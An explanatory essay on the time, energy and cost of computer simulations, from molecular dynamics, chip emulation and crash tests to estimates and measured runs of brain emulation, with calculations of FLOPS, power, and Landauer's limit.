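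Researchers run these simulations anyway because they record the position of every atom as a protein changes shape, which no microscope can do. A protein may go a millisecond or much longer without changing shape, but the change itself can take picoseconds or less. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center has a 64-node Anton 3 for public research, and *Anton 3 Capabilities and Enhanced Sampling* (Mackenzie, Robinson-Mosher and de Waal, 2025) gives the machine's best range as 500,000 to six million atoms. The centre's list of findings from Anton simulations includes an unexpected motion in a voltage-sensing protein, which may help to explain diseases involving channels in nerve cells.

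Carnegie Mellon University's *$3.15M from NIH To Fund Operation of Third-Generation Anton Supercomputer* gives the machine's operating budget for five years, which comes to about $1,700 a day. In a day, the machine simulates a span of time measured in microseconds.

Some simulations of atoms can avoid femtosecond steps. The steel of a nuclear reactor's pressure vessel changes over years of use as atoms occasionally jump from one place in the crystal to another. Kinetic Monte Carlo simulates these jumps one after another and skips the vibrations in between. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026) presents a faster program of this general kind for simulating metre-sized pieces of steel over years. The program closely matched the standard method at every temperature tested, but this test compared it with another model, not with real steel. The approach works because modellers know which events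 matter for how the steel ages.

### Chips and old computers

Microchips are hard to observe for a different reason: engineers can't probe most of the wires. Dr. Dobb's' *Simulator Sickness* (2002) describes how this came about. Early logic chips held only a few gates (small circuits that combine 0s and 1s), in packages large enough for hand-held probes. As chips shrank, manufacturers made versions with extra pins for reading internal signals, and later put debugging circuits inside the chip. In one family of Motorola processors, these circuits took up nearly a quarter of the core. With a simulation, engineers can read every signal without using any space on the chip, and they can start before the chip exists.

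This visibility takes a lot of computation if the model includes every gate. A hypothetical chip might have 100 million gates and run at three billion cycles per second, with a tenth of its gates changing in each cycle. An event-driven simulator saves work by updating a gate only when one of its inputs changes. If simulating each change takes 100 operations, one cycle takes a billion operations and one second of chip time takes 3 × 10^18. A computer that performs 10^11 operations per second would then have an S of 30 million. If the chip took a minute to start an operating system, the simulation would take 57 years.

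Engineers can test software sooner if they simulate only the effect of each instruction, not the gates. *Is Simulation as Good as The Real Thing?* (Dyck, 2002) describes Simics, a program that works this way. The chip maker AMD gave it to partner companies so they could test their software for a new processor before any hardware was ready. Simics can also record and replay everything in the simulated machine. However, the head of the company that made Simics called simulation "a poor technology to predict performance". A model that leaves out circuit timing can run the right instructions but give the wrong speed.

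A modern processor runs about a thousand times as many cycles per second as an old games console, but an accurate emulator of the console needs most of that advantage. *Simplicity Betrayed*, an article in Communications of the ACM, shows why, using the display of the TRS-80, a home computer from the late 1970s.

The simplest emulator in the article redraws the whole screen 60 times a second, and most programs look right. But when a program turns the screen from black to white, the boundary between the old and new pictures looks different than on the original machine. The real hardware draws one line at a time, so the emulator has to do the same to match it. The author then wrote a program to draw a finer diagonal line than the TRS-80 could supposedly display. The program worked on the improved emulator but failed on the real machine, because the emulator took 87 microseconds to draw a line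 and the hardware takes 64.

After more corrections, the emulator drew a twelfth of a character at a time and tracked individual processor cycles. The estimate's Δt had fallen by a factor of 33,000, from a sixtieth of a second to about half a microsecond. Imitating the soft, overlapping dots of an old television screen then took many times more work than that.

The same problem arises with consoles. The main processor of the Super Nintendo runs at up to 3.6 million cycles per second, while separate chips produce the picture and sound. The chips all work at once, but an emulator on a single processor core has to simulate them in turn, a little at a time, and keep them synchronized. If this takes 500 operations per cycle, one second of play needs 1.8 billion operations, a large share of what a modern core can do. On a slower computer, S rises above 1 and the game runs in slow motion.

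The TRS-80 example also weakens Lee's contrast between brains and machines built to a specification. The display's specification seemed complete, and the emulator followed it exactly, but the specification left out details that some programs could depend on. The author found them by comparing the emulator with a working TRS-80. A specification still helps a great deal, because engineers can check the circuit diagrams when something doesn't match.

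### Crash tests and nuclear weapons

Some systems are fast and easy to observe, but running them destroys something valuable. Car makers simulate crashes by dividing the car into small elements and calculating how each one deforms over a series of time steps. Each step has to be too short for a sound wave to cross an element. Sound travels about five kilometres per second in steel, so an element five millimetres wide needs a time step of about a microsecond.

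If a model has ten million elements and each needs 5,000 operations per step, one second of crash time would take 5 × 10^16 operations. On a cluster that sustains 10^12 operations per second, S would be 50,000, and a crash lasting a tenth of a second would take 83 minutes to simulate. If the cluster draws ten kilowatts, the simulation uses about 14 kilowatt-hours. A 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 56 kilometres per hour has only 0.05 kilowatt-hours of kinetic energy, so the simulated crash takes about 280 times as much energy as the real one. But the electricity costs around $1.40, and no car is destroyed. Engineers can then change the thickness of one beam and run the simulation again the same afternoon.

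Software, staff and the work of building the model cost far more than the electricity to run it. For a cheap part such as a plastic bracket, breaking a few real ones is often simpler. Simulating destructive tests is therefore worthwhile only when the saving per test or the number of tests is large enough to cover the fixed cost.

Danger, law and politics are the main obstacles to testing nuclear weapons. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, after more than a thousand tests, and its weapons laboratories then relied on simulation, smaller experiments and records of past explosions to assess ageing warheads. The nuclear part of an explosion lasts around a microsecond, so a simulation that took one day would have an S of nearly 10^11. The laboratories publish little about how long their full simulations take, but even a very large S would hardly matter because the alternative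 is an explosive test.

### Which simulations are cheaper, and which are worth a higher price

The table compares four of these cases. The crash figures come from the invented example above, and the energy ratio for molecules applies to the motor protein.

| System | Time step | Slowdown factor | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The universe (Frontiere and colleagues) | 22 million years on average | 1.6 × 10^-12 | about 10^-31 or less |
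| The climate (Klocke and colleagues) | 10 seconds (atmosphere) | 0.007 | below 10^-12 |
| A car crash | 1 microsecond | 50,000 | about 280 |
| A million atoms (Shaw and Moraes) | about 2 femtoseconds | 860 million | about 2 × 10^31 |

Simulation can save time and energy when a system is large and slow. Most of the saving comes from slowness, which allows long time steps. Size alone increases the computation needed, since a larger system has more parts. It helps only because large systems tend to change slowly, use a lot of energy and have averages that people care about. A modeller who needed to track every star in the universe, or every gust of wind on Earth, would lose most of the advantage.

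Simulating a small, fast system nearly always costs more than letting it run. The results are more valuable when the system is hard to observe, though that doesn't lower the cost. A biologist who can watch a protein directly has little reason to spend ten days of Anton's time simulating a millisecond of its motion.

Simulating a crash takes more time and energy than staging a real one but costs less money. Simulating a bracket may take more time, energy and money than testing a real one. The comparison depends on what a real run would destroy or endanger and on how many real runs the model replaces.

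A system can also belong to more than one group. The climate, for example, changes slowly enough for a computer to simulate it faster than real time, and it cannot be repeated. A brain is harder to classify because its inner workings are hard to observe, like those of a protein or a chip, but a model of whole neurons can take far longer time steps than a model of atoms.

### Whether a simulation can reveal anything new

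All of this assumes that people can learn something worth paying for from a simulation. One objection is that a computer only applies equations to a starting state, so its output was already contained in what the modeller put in and can't reveal anything new about the world.

The usual reply is that people don't know everything that follows from what they know. The rules of the Game of Life determine what happens to the R pentomino, for example, but nobody knew the outcome until someone ran it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John von Neumann noted in the early days of computing that physicists were doing many difficult experiments to find facts they could in principle have derived from theory. If a computer can do the derivation, they can learn the fact without the experiment.

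This reply works only as far as the equations are right, and philosophers disagree about how separate the question of whether they are right is from the computing. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss argue that simulation raises no new philosophical problem. In their view, whether the computer has solved the equations closely enough is a mathematical question, independent of whether the equations describe the system, which is a question that every other kind of model also raises.

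Eric Winsberg replies that in practice nobody can settle the two questions separately. Modellers often choose equations partly because a computer can handle them, and sometimes so that errors from dividing space into cells cancel out. They adjust the model and the method of calculation together until the results look right. The averaged rules for clouds and star formation come from this kind of adjustment. If Winsberg is right, confidence in a simulation depends on the track record of the model and method together, including how well their results have matched observations.

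That record is hardest to check where simulation is most useful, because people often simulate a system when they have few observations of it. They can still test parts of the model against experiments, or use a finer grid and see whether the answer changes. The philosopher Wendy Parker thinks modellers too often just place simulated and observed results side by side. Her stricter test is whether the simulation would probably have given a different result if the hypothesis were false. An unexpected motion in a simulated protein, for example, could come from the protein or from the approximate forces in the program. Welch and colleagues note that the main molecular dynamics programs implement different physics and often give different results. A motion that appears in only one of them is therefore weak evidence about the protein.

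The objection is correct about anything the modeller has left out entirely. Dr. Dobb's describes a Japanese test capsule, DASH, that failed to separate from its rocket because a draftsman had swapped some pins in a connector on the construction drawings. Engineers had used a different cable and connector for the ground tests, so no number of them would have revealed the mistake. Similarly, a brain emulation could reveal consequences of its neurons and connections that nobody had worked out, but not the effects of a chemical signal that the model leaves out. Researchers would have to find that signal in a living brain.

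## Calculated costs of emulating a human brain

Nobody has emulated a human brain, so estimates of the computing it would take come from calculation. The usual method, as for other systems, is to multiply the number of parts by the operations per update and the updates per second. The result is the speed a computer would need to keep pace with the brain, measured in FLOPS (floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps, per second). Published estimates range from 10^15 FLOPS to more than 10^30, depending on the level of detail.

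### The cost of one neuron

The cheapest spiking model in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its only state variable is u, the voltage across the cell's membrane. At every time step, the program calculates

new u = u + a × (rest − u) + input

The constant a determines how fast the voltage u leaks back to its resting value, and the input is what has arrived from other neurons. When u passes a threshold, the program records a spike and resets u. The formula takes four operations (a subtraction, a multiplication and two additions), so simulating a neuron takes four operations per millisecond at one step per millisecond, and 40 at ten steps per millisecond. Zanichelli and colleagues give the same range.

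The Hodgkin-Huxley model, based on measurements of a squid's giant nerve fibre, also represents what causes a spike. Sodium and potassium flow through channels in the membrane, which open and close at rates that depend on the voltage. The model has at least four state variables and takes about 1,200 operations to simulate one millisecond.

Eugene Izhikevich's 2003 model produces similar spikes with much less computation. It has two state variables and takes about 13 operations per millisecond. In a comparison that Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, Izhikevich credited it with 21 features of real neurons' firing, such as bursts of spikes, compared with 19 for Hodgkin-Huxley and three for the simplest integrate-and-fire model. But it doesn't represent the sodium and potassium currents, so it couldn't predict the effect of a drug that blocks sodium channels. Zanichelli and colleagues also note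 that the model's behaviour can change with the size of the time step, and that accurate results can take hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond rather than 13.

All three models treat a neuron as a single point. A compartment model divides the neuron's branches into short compartments, solves a set of equations for each one and lets current flow between neighbours. Sandberg and Bostrom give a common guideline that a compartment should be no longer than a tenth of the length constant, the distance over which a steady voltage fades to about a third of its value. In heavily branching neurons, the gaps between branches are so short that compartments have to be ten microns or less. Sandberg and Bostrom assume about 10,000 compartments per neuron, or one for every synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments per neuron may be enough for many purposes.

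The table multiplies each cost by 86 billion neurons and 1,000 milliseconds. It leaves out the synapses.

| Neuron model | Operations per neuron per millisecond | FLOPS for all the brain's neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4 to 40 | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | 6,000 | 5 × 10^17 |
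| Hodgkin-Huxley, 10,000 compartments | 12 million | 10^21 |

A modeller could go further and simulate the molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues think this is unrealistic even for a single neuron over any useful length of time. They expect molecular simulations to help indirectly, by supplying numbers for the simpler models.

### The range from 10^15 to 10^30

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap made estimates for a series of levels of detail. These are the main ones:

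| Level of detail | Things to update | Updates per second | FLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 100 | 10^15 |
| Spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 1,000 | 10^18 |
| Compartments | 10^16 state variables | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| Amounts of each protein | 10^19 amounts | 10,000 | 10^26 |
| Protein complexes by state and location | 10^21 amounts | 1 million | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 |

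The usual range quoted is 10^15 to 10^30 floating-point operations per second. At the low end, the model averages the activity of about a thousand neurons at a time, so it contains no individual neurons or spikes. At 10^30, it divides the brain into 10^16 compartments and tracks a thousand kinds of protein in each, in a hundred states or places. The roadmap's estimate for modeling single molecules is 10^43.

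Some of the roadmap's arithmetic is wrong. It gives 10^18 FLOPS for spiking neurons, but 10^15 connections at ten operations each, 1,000 times a second, require 10^19. It gives 10^22 FLOPS for compartments, but 10^15 compartments at 1,000 operations each per millisecond require 10^21. The excess comes from multiplying by 10,000 steps per second, as if the 1,000 operations covered only a tenth of a millisecond. An appendix gives 1.2 × 10^18 FLOPS for almost the same model, but that is the number of operations per millisecond, so the correct figure is 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPS.

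The same appendix makes a larger mistake about memory, which Zanichelli and colleagues repeat. The model's 10^15 compartments need 14 bytes each, for a total of 14 petabytes, or 1.12 × 10^17 bits. The appendix gives 1.12 × 10^28 bits, which is exactly 10^11 times too large, probably because someone counted the 10^11 neurons twice. The correct amount is about two and a half times the memory of El Capitan, an American supercomputer with 5.4 petabytes.

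An emulation would also need a body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures imply about 10^14 FLOPS for a detailed body and several times that for surroundings convincing to every sense. Together these are negligible next to the estimate of 10^18 FLOPS, but they would raise the lowest estimate by about half.

### Updating synapses only when a spike arrives

Synapses account for most of the computation in many of these estimates because there are so many of them. If a program updates 10^14 synapses every 0.1 milliseconds, it makes 10^18 updates per second, and each update may take several operations.

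Nearly all of those updates happen when no spike has arrived. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) cites a calculation that if neurons averaged more than about three spikes per second, they would use more energy than the brain consumes. If each synapse receives one spike per second, only one update in 10,000 deals with a new spike, and the others only reduce the remaining effect of the last one.

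A program can often skip the fading, because it follows a formula. If the effect of a spike decays exponentially, then after a time t it has shrunk to

strength × e^(−t/τ)

where τ is a constant that describes how quickly it fades. The program can store the time of the last spike and calculate the decay in one go when the next spike arrives. This is event-driven simulation, the method that chip engineers use for gates. It reduces 10^18 synapse updates per second to 10^14.

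The real saving is much less than 10,000-fold, partly because the neurons still need updating. At one update every 0.1 milliseconds, 86 billion neurons need 8.6 × 10^14 updates per second, over eight times as many as the synapses now need. Updating a neuron only when a spike arrives hardly helps if it has many inputs. A neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, gets a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average, so the program would update it as often as before.

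Sandberg and Bostrom give formulas for the cost of the two methods, which in simplified form are

time-stepped: A × N/Δt + B × F × N × p
event-driven: C × F × N × p

N is the number of neurons, F is how often each one fires, p is the number of synapses per neuron, and A, B and C are the amounts of computation per update or spike. With one spike per second, 10,000 synapses per neuron and time steps (Δt) of 0.1 milliseconds, N/Δt and F × N × p both equal 10,000 × N. They conclude that the two methods are about equally fast. The 10,000-fold saving is available only to programs that update every synapse at every step, and their time-stepped program already leaves synapses alone until a spike arrives.

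Each event also takes more work than a routine update. The program has to queue the spike, retrieve it at the right moment, find the receiving synapses in memory and often send a message to another chip. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are even harder to simulate, because their voltage and channels keep changing between spikes in ways that no simple formula describes. With five compartments each, they would need about 5 × 10^17 FLOPS even if the synapses required no computation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the overall saving as "a couple" of orders of magnitude in one place and "several" in another.

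### Two scenarios from 2025, and a different question

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the requirements for two kinds of model. The simpler one has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and synapses whose effect rises and then fades after each spike. The more detailed one has five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, and synapses that weaken or strengthen for a few seconds after heavy use. They conclude that emulating a human brain with either model would take a very large cluster of chips, though no larger than the biggest clusters that AI companies were building. But both models leave out the chemical signals that spread beyond single synapses. They also leave out lasting changes in synapses, so the emulated person could not form new memories.

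Maximilian Schons, who led that project, later wrote in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the simplest human-scale model would need about 10^19 FLOPS, one to three petabytes of memory and 20,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI. With 10^14 synapses and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, 10^19 FLOPS allows about ten operations per synapse update.

Schons warns that these chips would spend most of their time moving data, and a rough calculation shows why. Reading one four-byte number for each synapse means reading 4 × 10^14 bytes at every step. Each second of brain time takes 10,000 steps, which brings the total to 4 × 10^18 bytes. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 reads about three trillion bytes per second from its memory, so an emulation on 20,000 of them would run almost 70 times slower than the brain, even if the arithmetic took no time.

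This problem has been getting worse, because chips' arithmetic speed has grown faster than their memory. Zanichelli and colleagues compare El Capitan with Japan's Earth Simulator, a leading machine of 2004. El Capitan does arithmetic about 42,000 times faster but has only 540 times as much memory. Estimates in FLOPS therefore tend to understate how long an emulation would take.

More detail could change which parts of the brain take the most computation to emulate. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, think the largest existing computers are roughly powerful enough to model every synapse, although the simulation they base this on ran about 120 times slower than a brain. They expect that adding learning and realistic branches may eventually make neurons take more computation than synapses. The 10,000-compartment row in the first table shows how quickly this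 could happen.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how much computing is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain does. He consulted more than 30 experts, considered four methods of estimation, and wrote in a summary for Open Philanthropy that 10^15 FLOPS is more likely than not enough. The roadmap's lowest estimate is also 10^15 FLOPS, but matching people at translation or chess takes only a simulation, so Carlsmith's estimate doesn't show that this much computing would be enough to emulate a particular person.

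### From operations to watts

Converting FLOPS to watts requires knowing how many operations a chip performs per joule. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical peak of 100,000 H100 chips at over 10^20 FLOPS, or about 10^15 each. Nvidia rates the server version of the H100 at up to 700 watts, which gives about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule. Cooling and networking also use power, so 10^12 is a reasonable round number for a whole data centre.

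| FLOPS | Level of detail in the roadmap | Power | Energy ratio to a 20-watt brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | Groups of neurons | 1 kilowatt | 50 |
| 10^18 | Spiking neurons | 1 megawatt | 50,000 |
| 10^22 | Compartments | 10 gigawatts | 500 million |
| 10^30 | Protein complexes | 10^18 watts | 5 × 10^16 |

A kilowatt runs a small electric heater, and ten gigawatts is the output of about ten large nuclear reactors. The figure in the last row is around eight times the power of all the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

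These figures are optimistic for brain models. The H100 reaches its peak only when it multiplies large matrices of 16-bit numbers, which have a precision of about three digits. AI programs spend most of their time doing this, but neuron models mostly don't. The cosmological simulation on Frontier, which used older chips and did more varied work, performed only about 2 × 10^10 operations per joule, assuming Frontier drew 20 megawatts. At that rate, 10^18 FLOPS would take about 50 megawatts.

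The brain also uses very little energy for each signal. Sandberg reports an estimate by the physicist Karlheinz Meier that passing one spike across one synapse takes about 10^-14 joules. A computer that performs 10^12 operations per joule and needs ten operations to simulate the same event uses 10^-11 joules. Even an event-driven program that did no unnecessary work would therefore use about a thousand times as much energy per synaptic event as the brain.

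### Krauss's ten terawatts

The physicist Lawrence Krauss made a much more pessimistic estimate in 2015. He wrote that a computer with the storage and processing power of the human mind would need more than ten terawatts, about half of all the power humanity uses. He put the brain's own power at ten watts, so the computer would use a trillion times as much. Chips would have to double in efficiency 40 times to match the brain. He calculated that this would take 120 years at three years per doubling.

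Krauss gave no number of operations, so Sandberg worked backwards to estimate one. The world's computers at the time used about 25 nanojoules per operation on average, and at that rate ten terawatts could power 4 × 10^20 operations per second. With more efficient GPUs, it could power 10^22. Sandberg pointed out that this is higher than most estimates of the brain's operations per second. The only similar estimate he found came from the philosopher Paul Thagard, who suggested that individual protein molecules might count as computing elements. Sandberg also thought that efficiency doubled every 1.57 years, which would reduce the 120 years to about 63.

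Sandberg's more general objection was that choosing a number of operations and converting it to energy "will give you any answer you want". This applies to the table above as much as to Krauss. A compartment model would need ten gigawatts, a thousandth of Krauss's figure, but a model that tracks the chemicals in each compartment, which the roadmap puts at 10^25 FLOPS, would need about ten terawatts. Krauss's figure is therefore possible for a very detailed emulation. But he was writing about thinking computers in general, and Sandberg replied that these needn't imitate neurons at all. For example, a computer can sort a thousand items in microseconds, while a person takes about an hour.

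Chips have improved quickly since then. Sandberg's example of a good GPU, the Titan X, performed about 2.5 × 10^10 operations per joule, and the H100's peak efficiency is more than 50 times that. Much of the gain comes from using shorter numbers and circuits specialized for matrix calculations, and neither change can be repeated indefinitely. Forty doublings would also bring 25 nanojoules per operation down to about 2.3 × 10^-20 joules, close to a physical limit.

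### Landauer's limit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

minimum energy = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum is about 3.0 × 10^-21 joules per bit. A brain that used all of its 20 watts to erase bits could erase at most 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second.

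Sandberg's paper uses 1.3 × 10^-21 joules for the same limit and gets 1.6 × 10^22 erasures per second. The error may come from using a base-10 logarithm instead of the natural one, since that produces his figure. It affects a later comparison, in which he divides the erasures among 100 billion neurons with 8,000 synapses each and gets 20 million per second for each synapse. Running the Hodgkin-Huxley equations for one compartment takes 1.2 million operations per second, so he concludes that the synapse's share of the brain's energy is enough for 16.6 erasures per operation. With the correct limit, each synapse gets 8.4 million erasures per second, or seven per operation.

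The correction strengthens his point that synapses are efficient. If each operation in the model erases more than seven bits, no ordinary computer could run the model at body temperature on the brain's 20 watts. Sandberg suggests a very cold computer could do much better, since the limit falls with temperature. But a refrigerator that releases the heat into a warm room also needs energy, and even an ideal one would use up the whole saving.

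The figure of seven is hard to interpret because an arithmetic operation doesn't erase a fixed number of bits. Adding two 16-bit whole numbers and keeping only the sum turns 32 bits into 17, so the computer loses about 15. If it also keeps one of the original numbers, it can recover the other by subtraction, so the addition itself needn't erase anything. Real chips erase many more bits in their intermediate circuits. In principle, a reversible computer could avoid nearly all of this erasure by keeping enough information to run each calculation backwards, although correcting its errors would still take energy.

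At 10^12 operations per joule, present chips use over 300 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit for each operation. Even if an operation had to erase a thousand bits, the limit would still allow a more than 300,000-fold improvement in efficiency.

Carlsmith also considered what Landauer's principle implies for the brain, and discussed it with a physicist in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020). The principle limits how many bits the brain can erase, but not how many operations an emulation might need. A model running at 10^26 FLOPS performs about 15,000 times as many operations each second as the maximum number of bits the brain could erase in that time. The model can need more operations because it has to calculate chemical changes that simply happen in the brain.

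The brain may also erase far fewer bits than its energy would allow. Sandberg cites a study by Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf, who found that a network of simple model neurons loses about one bit of information about its earlier state per neuron per spike. For 10^11 neurons firing once per second, that is 10^11 bits per second, which would take a minimum of only 3 × 10^-10 watts to erase. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound, since it comes from a simplified neuron and doesn't show how to build a computer that wastes so little energy. But it does mean that Landauer's limit alone can't show that an emulation must use more energy than a brain.

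## Measured costs of the largest brain simulations

Several teams have run models with as many neurons as a mouse's cortex or a whole human brain and published how fast the models ran. Power figures are much rarer, so most of the energy ratios below combine a measured speed with the machine's known or assumed power.

### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025, Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex, the outer layer of its brain, with nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The Allen Institute, which supplied the biological data, counts 86 connected regions in the model and describes the simulated activity as a resting state. Each simulated second took at most 32 seconds to compute, so S was at most 32. Anton Arkhipov, who led the American side of the project, told GeekWire that even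 much smaller simulations with this level of detail often run thousands of times slower than the brain.

The model represents each neuron as a tree of hundreds of compartments. The website of Neulite, the program that ran the model, describes the neurons as "perisomatic". In models of this type, the channels that produce spikes are at the cell body, and the branches only conduct current. The simulation therefore includes the shape of each neuron's branches but not the local spikes that real branches can produce.

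Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, report that the run used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, or one node for every 62 neurons. They estimate its speed at 7.3 × 10^15 operations per second. Each simulated second took 32 seconds to run, which at that speed is 2.3 × 10^17 operations, or about 26 million per neuron per simulated millisecond.

The measured rate is about 70 times what the operation counts for simple neurons would predict. At 1,200 operations per compartment per millisecond, a neuron with 300 compartments should take 360,000 operations per millisecond. The simulation takes more because real neurons have more kinds of channel than Hodgkin and Huxley's squid fibre, and the program must also solve for the current between compartments, often in shorter time steps. At the measured rate, simulating 86 billion neurons in real time would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOPS. That is close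 to the corrected estimate for the roadmap's compartment model, which assumed 10,000 compartments per neuron.

The energy ratio needs two more figures, the computer's power and the cortex's. Fugaku drew about 30 megawatts in the benchmark test that ranks supercomputers. The simulation used 92 percent of the nodes, so its share would be about 27.5 megawatts. The energy for one simulated second is then

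27.5 million watts × 32 seconds = 880 million joules

or 244 kilowatt-hours.

A mouse's cortex weighs about 0.17 grams and burns roughly one micromole of glucose per gram per minute. A micromole of glucose releases about 2.8 joules, so the cortex uses

0.17 × 1 × 2.8 / 60 ≈ 0.008 watts

Dividing 880 million joules by 0.008 joules gives an energy ratio of about 10^11. Both inputs are approximate. Fugaku may have drawn less power than in the benchmark, since its arithmetic circuits were mostly idle, and measurements of glucose use vary with the animal's state. If Fugaku used half as much power and the cortex twice as much, the ratio would still be nearly 30 billion.

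The table of calculated values gave a ratio of only 500 million for a compartment model of a human brain. Most of the difference comes from the computer's efficiency. The table is based on 10^12 operations per joule, but the computer performed 7.3 × 10^15 operations per second at 27.5 megawatts, which is only about 270 million per joule.

Simulating an hour of the mouse's resting state would take 32 hours and about $88,000 of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Arkhipov thinks a whole macaque brain, with six billion neurons, would fit in Fugaku's memory. But if computing time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating one second of the monkey's brain activity would take about six hours.

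### Models with as many neurons as a human brain

Models of human size use much simpler neurons. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022; journal version 2024), Lu, Du and colleagues simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons on 14,012 GPUs. Each simulated second took 65 seconds when the neurons fired an average of seven spikes per second, and 119 seconds when they averaged 30.

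*Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that an earlier simulation on Japan's K computer, with 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses, took 2,482 seconds to simulate one second. Lu and colleagues' model had over four times as many synapses and ran 38 times faster at its lowest firing rate.

Lu and colleagues based their model on scans of one author's brain, so it was more than a scaling test, which only measures how speed changes with size. They used the scans to decide how many neurons to put in each of about 24,000 small blocks of tissue, and how likely the blocks were to connect. Scans can't show individual synapses, so the program assigned those at random within these limits. Neurons in the cortex received an average of 1,000 connections each, and those in the cerebellum received 100.

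These averages add up to about 23.9 trillion synapses, half of the 47.8 trillion that Lu and colleagues report. The team may have counted each connection twice, because the model gives both excitatory and inhibitory connections a fast and a slow receptor. If so, the model had an even smaller share of the brain's synapses than the reported total suggests.

If each GPU and its share of the other hardware drew 300 watts, the computer drew 4.2 megawatts. At S = 65, the energy ratio would be 4,200,000 × 65 / 20, or about 14 million. This is lower than the ratio for the mouse simulation on Fugaku because the human-scale model represents each neuron as a single point, although it has almost 10,000 times as many neurons.

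News reports have described an even larger run. In *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, Tangermann wrote that a team at Germany's Jülich Research Centre had demonstrated that a network could be scaled up to match the human cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections and run on the supercomputer JUPITER. The team leader, Markus Diesmann, also co-wrote *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), which makes a weaker claim.

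The largest network that Golosio and colleagues ran had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. To estimate the memory and construction time that larger networks would need, they had four GPUs each build one share of a network, as if thousands of others were building the rest. These tests didn't simulate any neurons firing. The JUPITER figure is an extrapolation of how large a network would fit on that machine, so the paper gives no slowdown factor for it. Even the Leonardo run was a scaling test, because the network was wired at random.

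The same paper includes a more realistic model of 32 visual areas in a macaque's cortex. Each area is represented by a patch of one square millimetre with its natural density of neurons and synapses. The model has 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, almost as many synapses as the mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku. But it treats each neuron as a single point, so 32 GPUs were enough to run it about 15 times slower than a brain. At 300 watts each, the GPUs would use about 0.04 kilowatt-hours per simulated second, roughly 6,000 times less than the Fugaku simulation.

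In September 2026, Feng and colleagues reported a run with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. Like Lu and colleagues, they used simple integrate-and-fire neurons, and they used brain scans to set the number of neurons and the chance of a connection in each part of the brain. They report that the main stage of their largest test took about 49 minutes to compute, but not how much brain activity it covered, so S and the energy ratio are unknown.

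| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Slowdown factor | Energy per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million, with hundreds of compartments each | 26 billion | up to 32 | 244 kWh |
| Macaque visual areas (Golosio and colleagues) | 4.1 million points | 24 billion | 15 | 0.04 kWh |
| Human scale (Lu and colleagues) | 86 billion points | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 | 76 to 139 kWh |
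| Human scale (Feng and colleagues) | 86 billion points | 100 trillion | not given | not given |

The energy figures rest on the power assumptions above.

### Small brains and special hardware

Computers can already simulate small nervous systems in real time. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Simulating them with five compartments each would take about 1.8 billion operations per second, so a laptop that performs ten billion could run them five times faster than real time. Worm models that reproduce basic behaviours also simulate the body and its surroundings, which can easily take more computing than the neurons.

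A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single modern GPU could run either animal's brain, and a rough calculation for the fly supports this. At four bytes per synapse and 0.1-millisecond steps, as in the human brain calculation, the GPU would have to read 2.2 trillion bytes to simulate one second of the fly's brain activity. An H100 can do this slightly faster than real time, even without event-driven methods.

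Simulating a fly's brain on a GPU would still use far more energy than the brain itself. If a fly's neurons use about as much power as a human's, roughly 0.23 nanowatts each, the fly's brain runs on 32 microwatts. A 700-watt GPU that takes 0.7 seconds to simulate each second of brain activity (S = 0.7) would then use about 15 million times as much energy as the brain, similar to the estimated ratio for Lu and colleagues' human-scale run.

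A single modern server can also simulate a small piece of mammalian cortex faster than real time. *Constructive community race* (2025) reviews work on the model, a widely used test case that represents the tissue under about one square millimetre of cortical surface, with roughly 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Programmers have used it to find bottlenecks on single GPUs, but it is too small to benefit from thousands of them.

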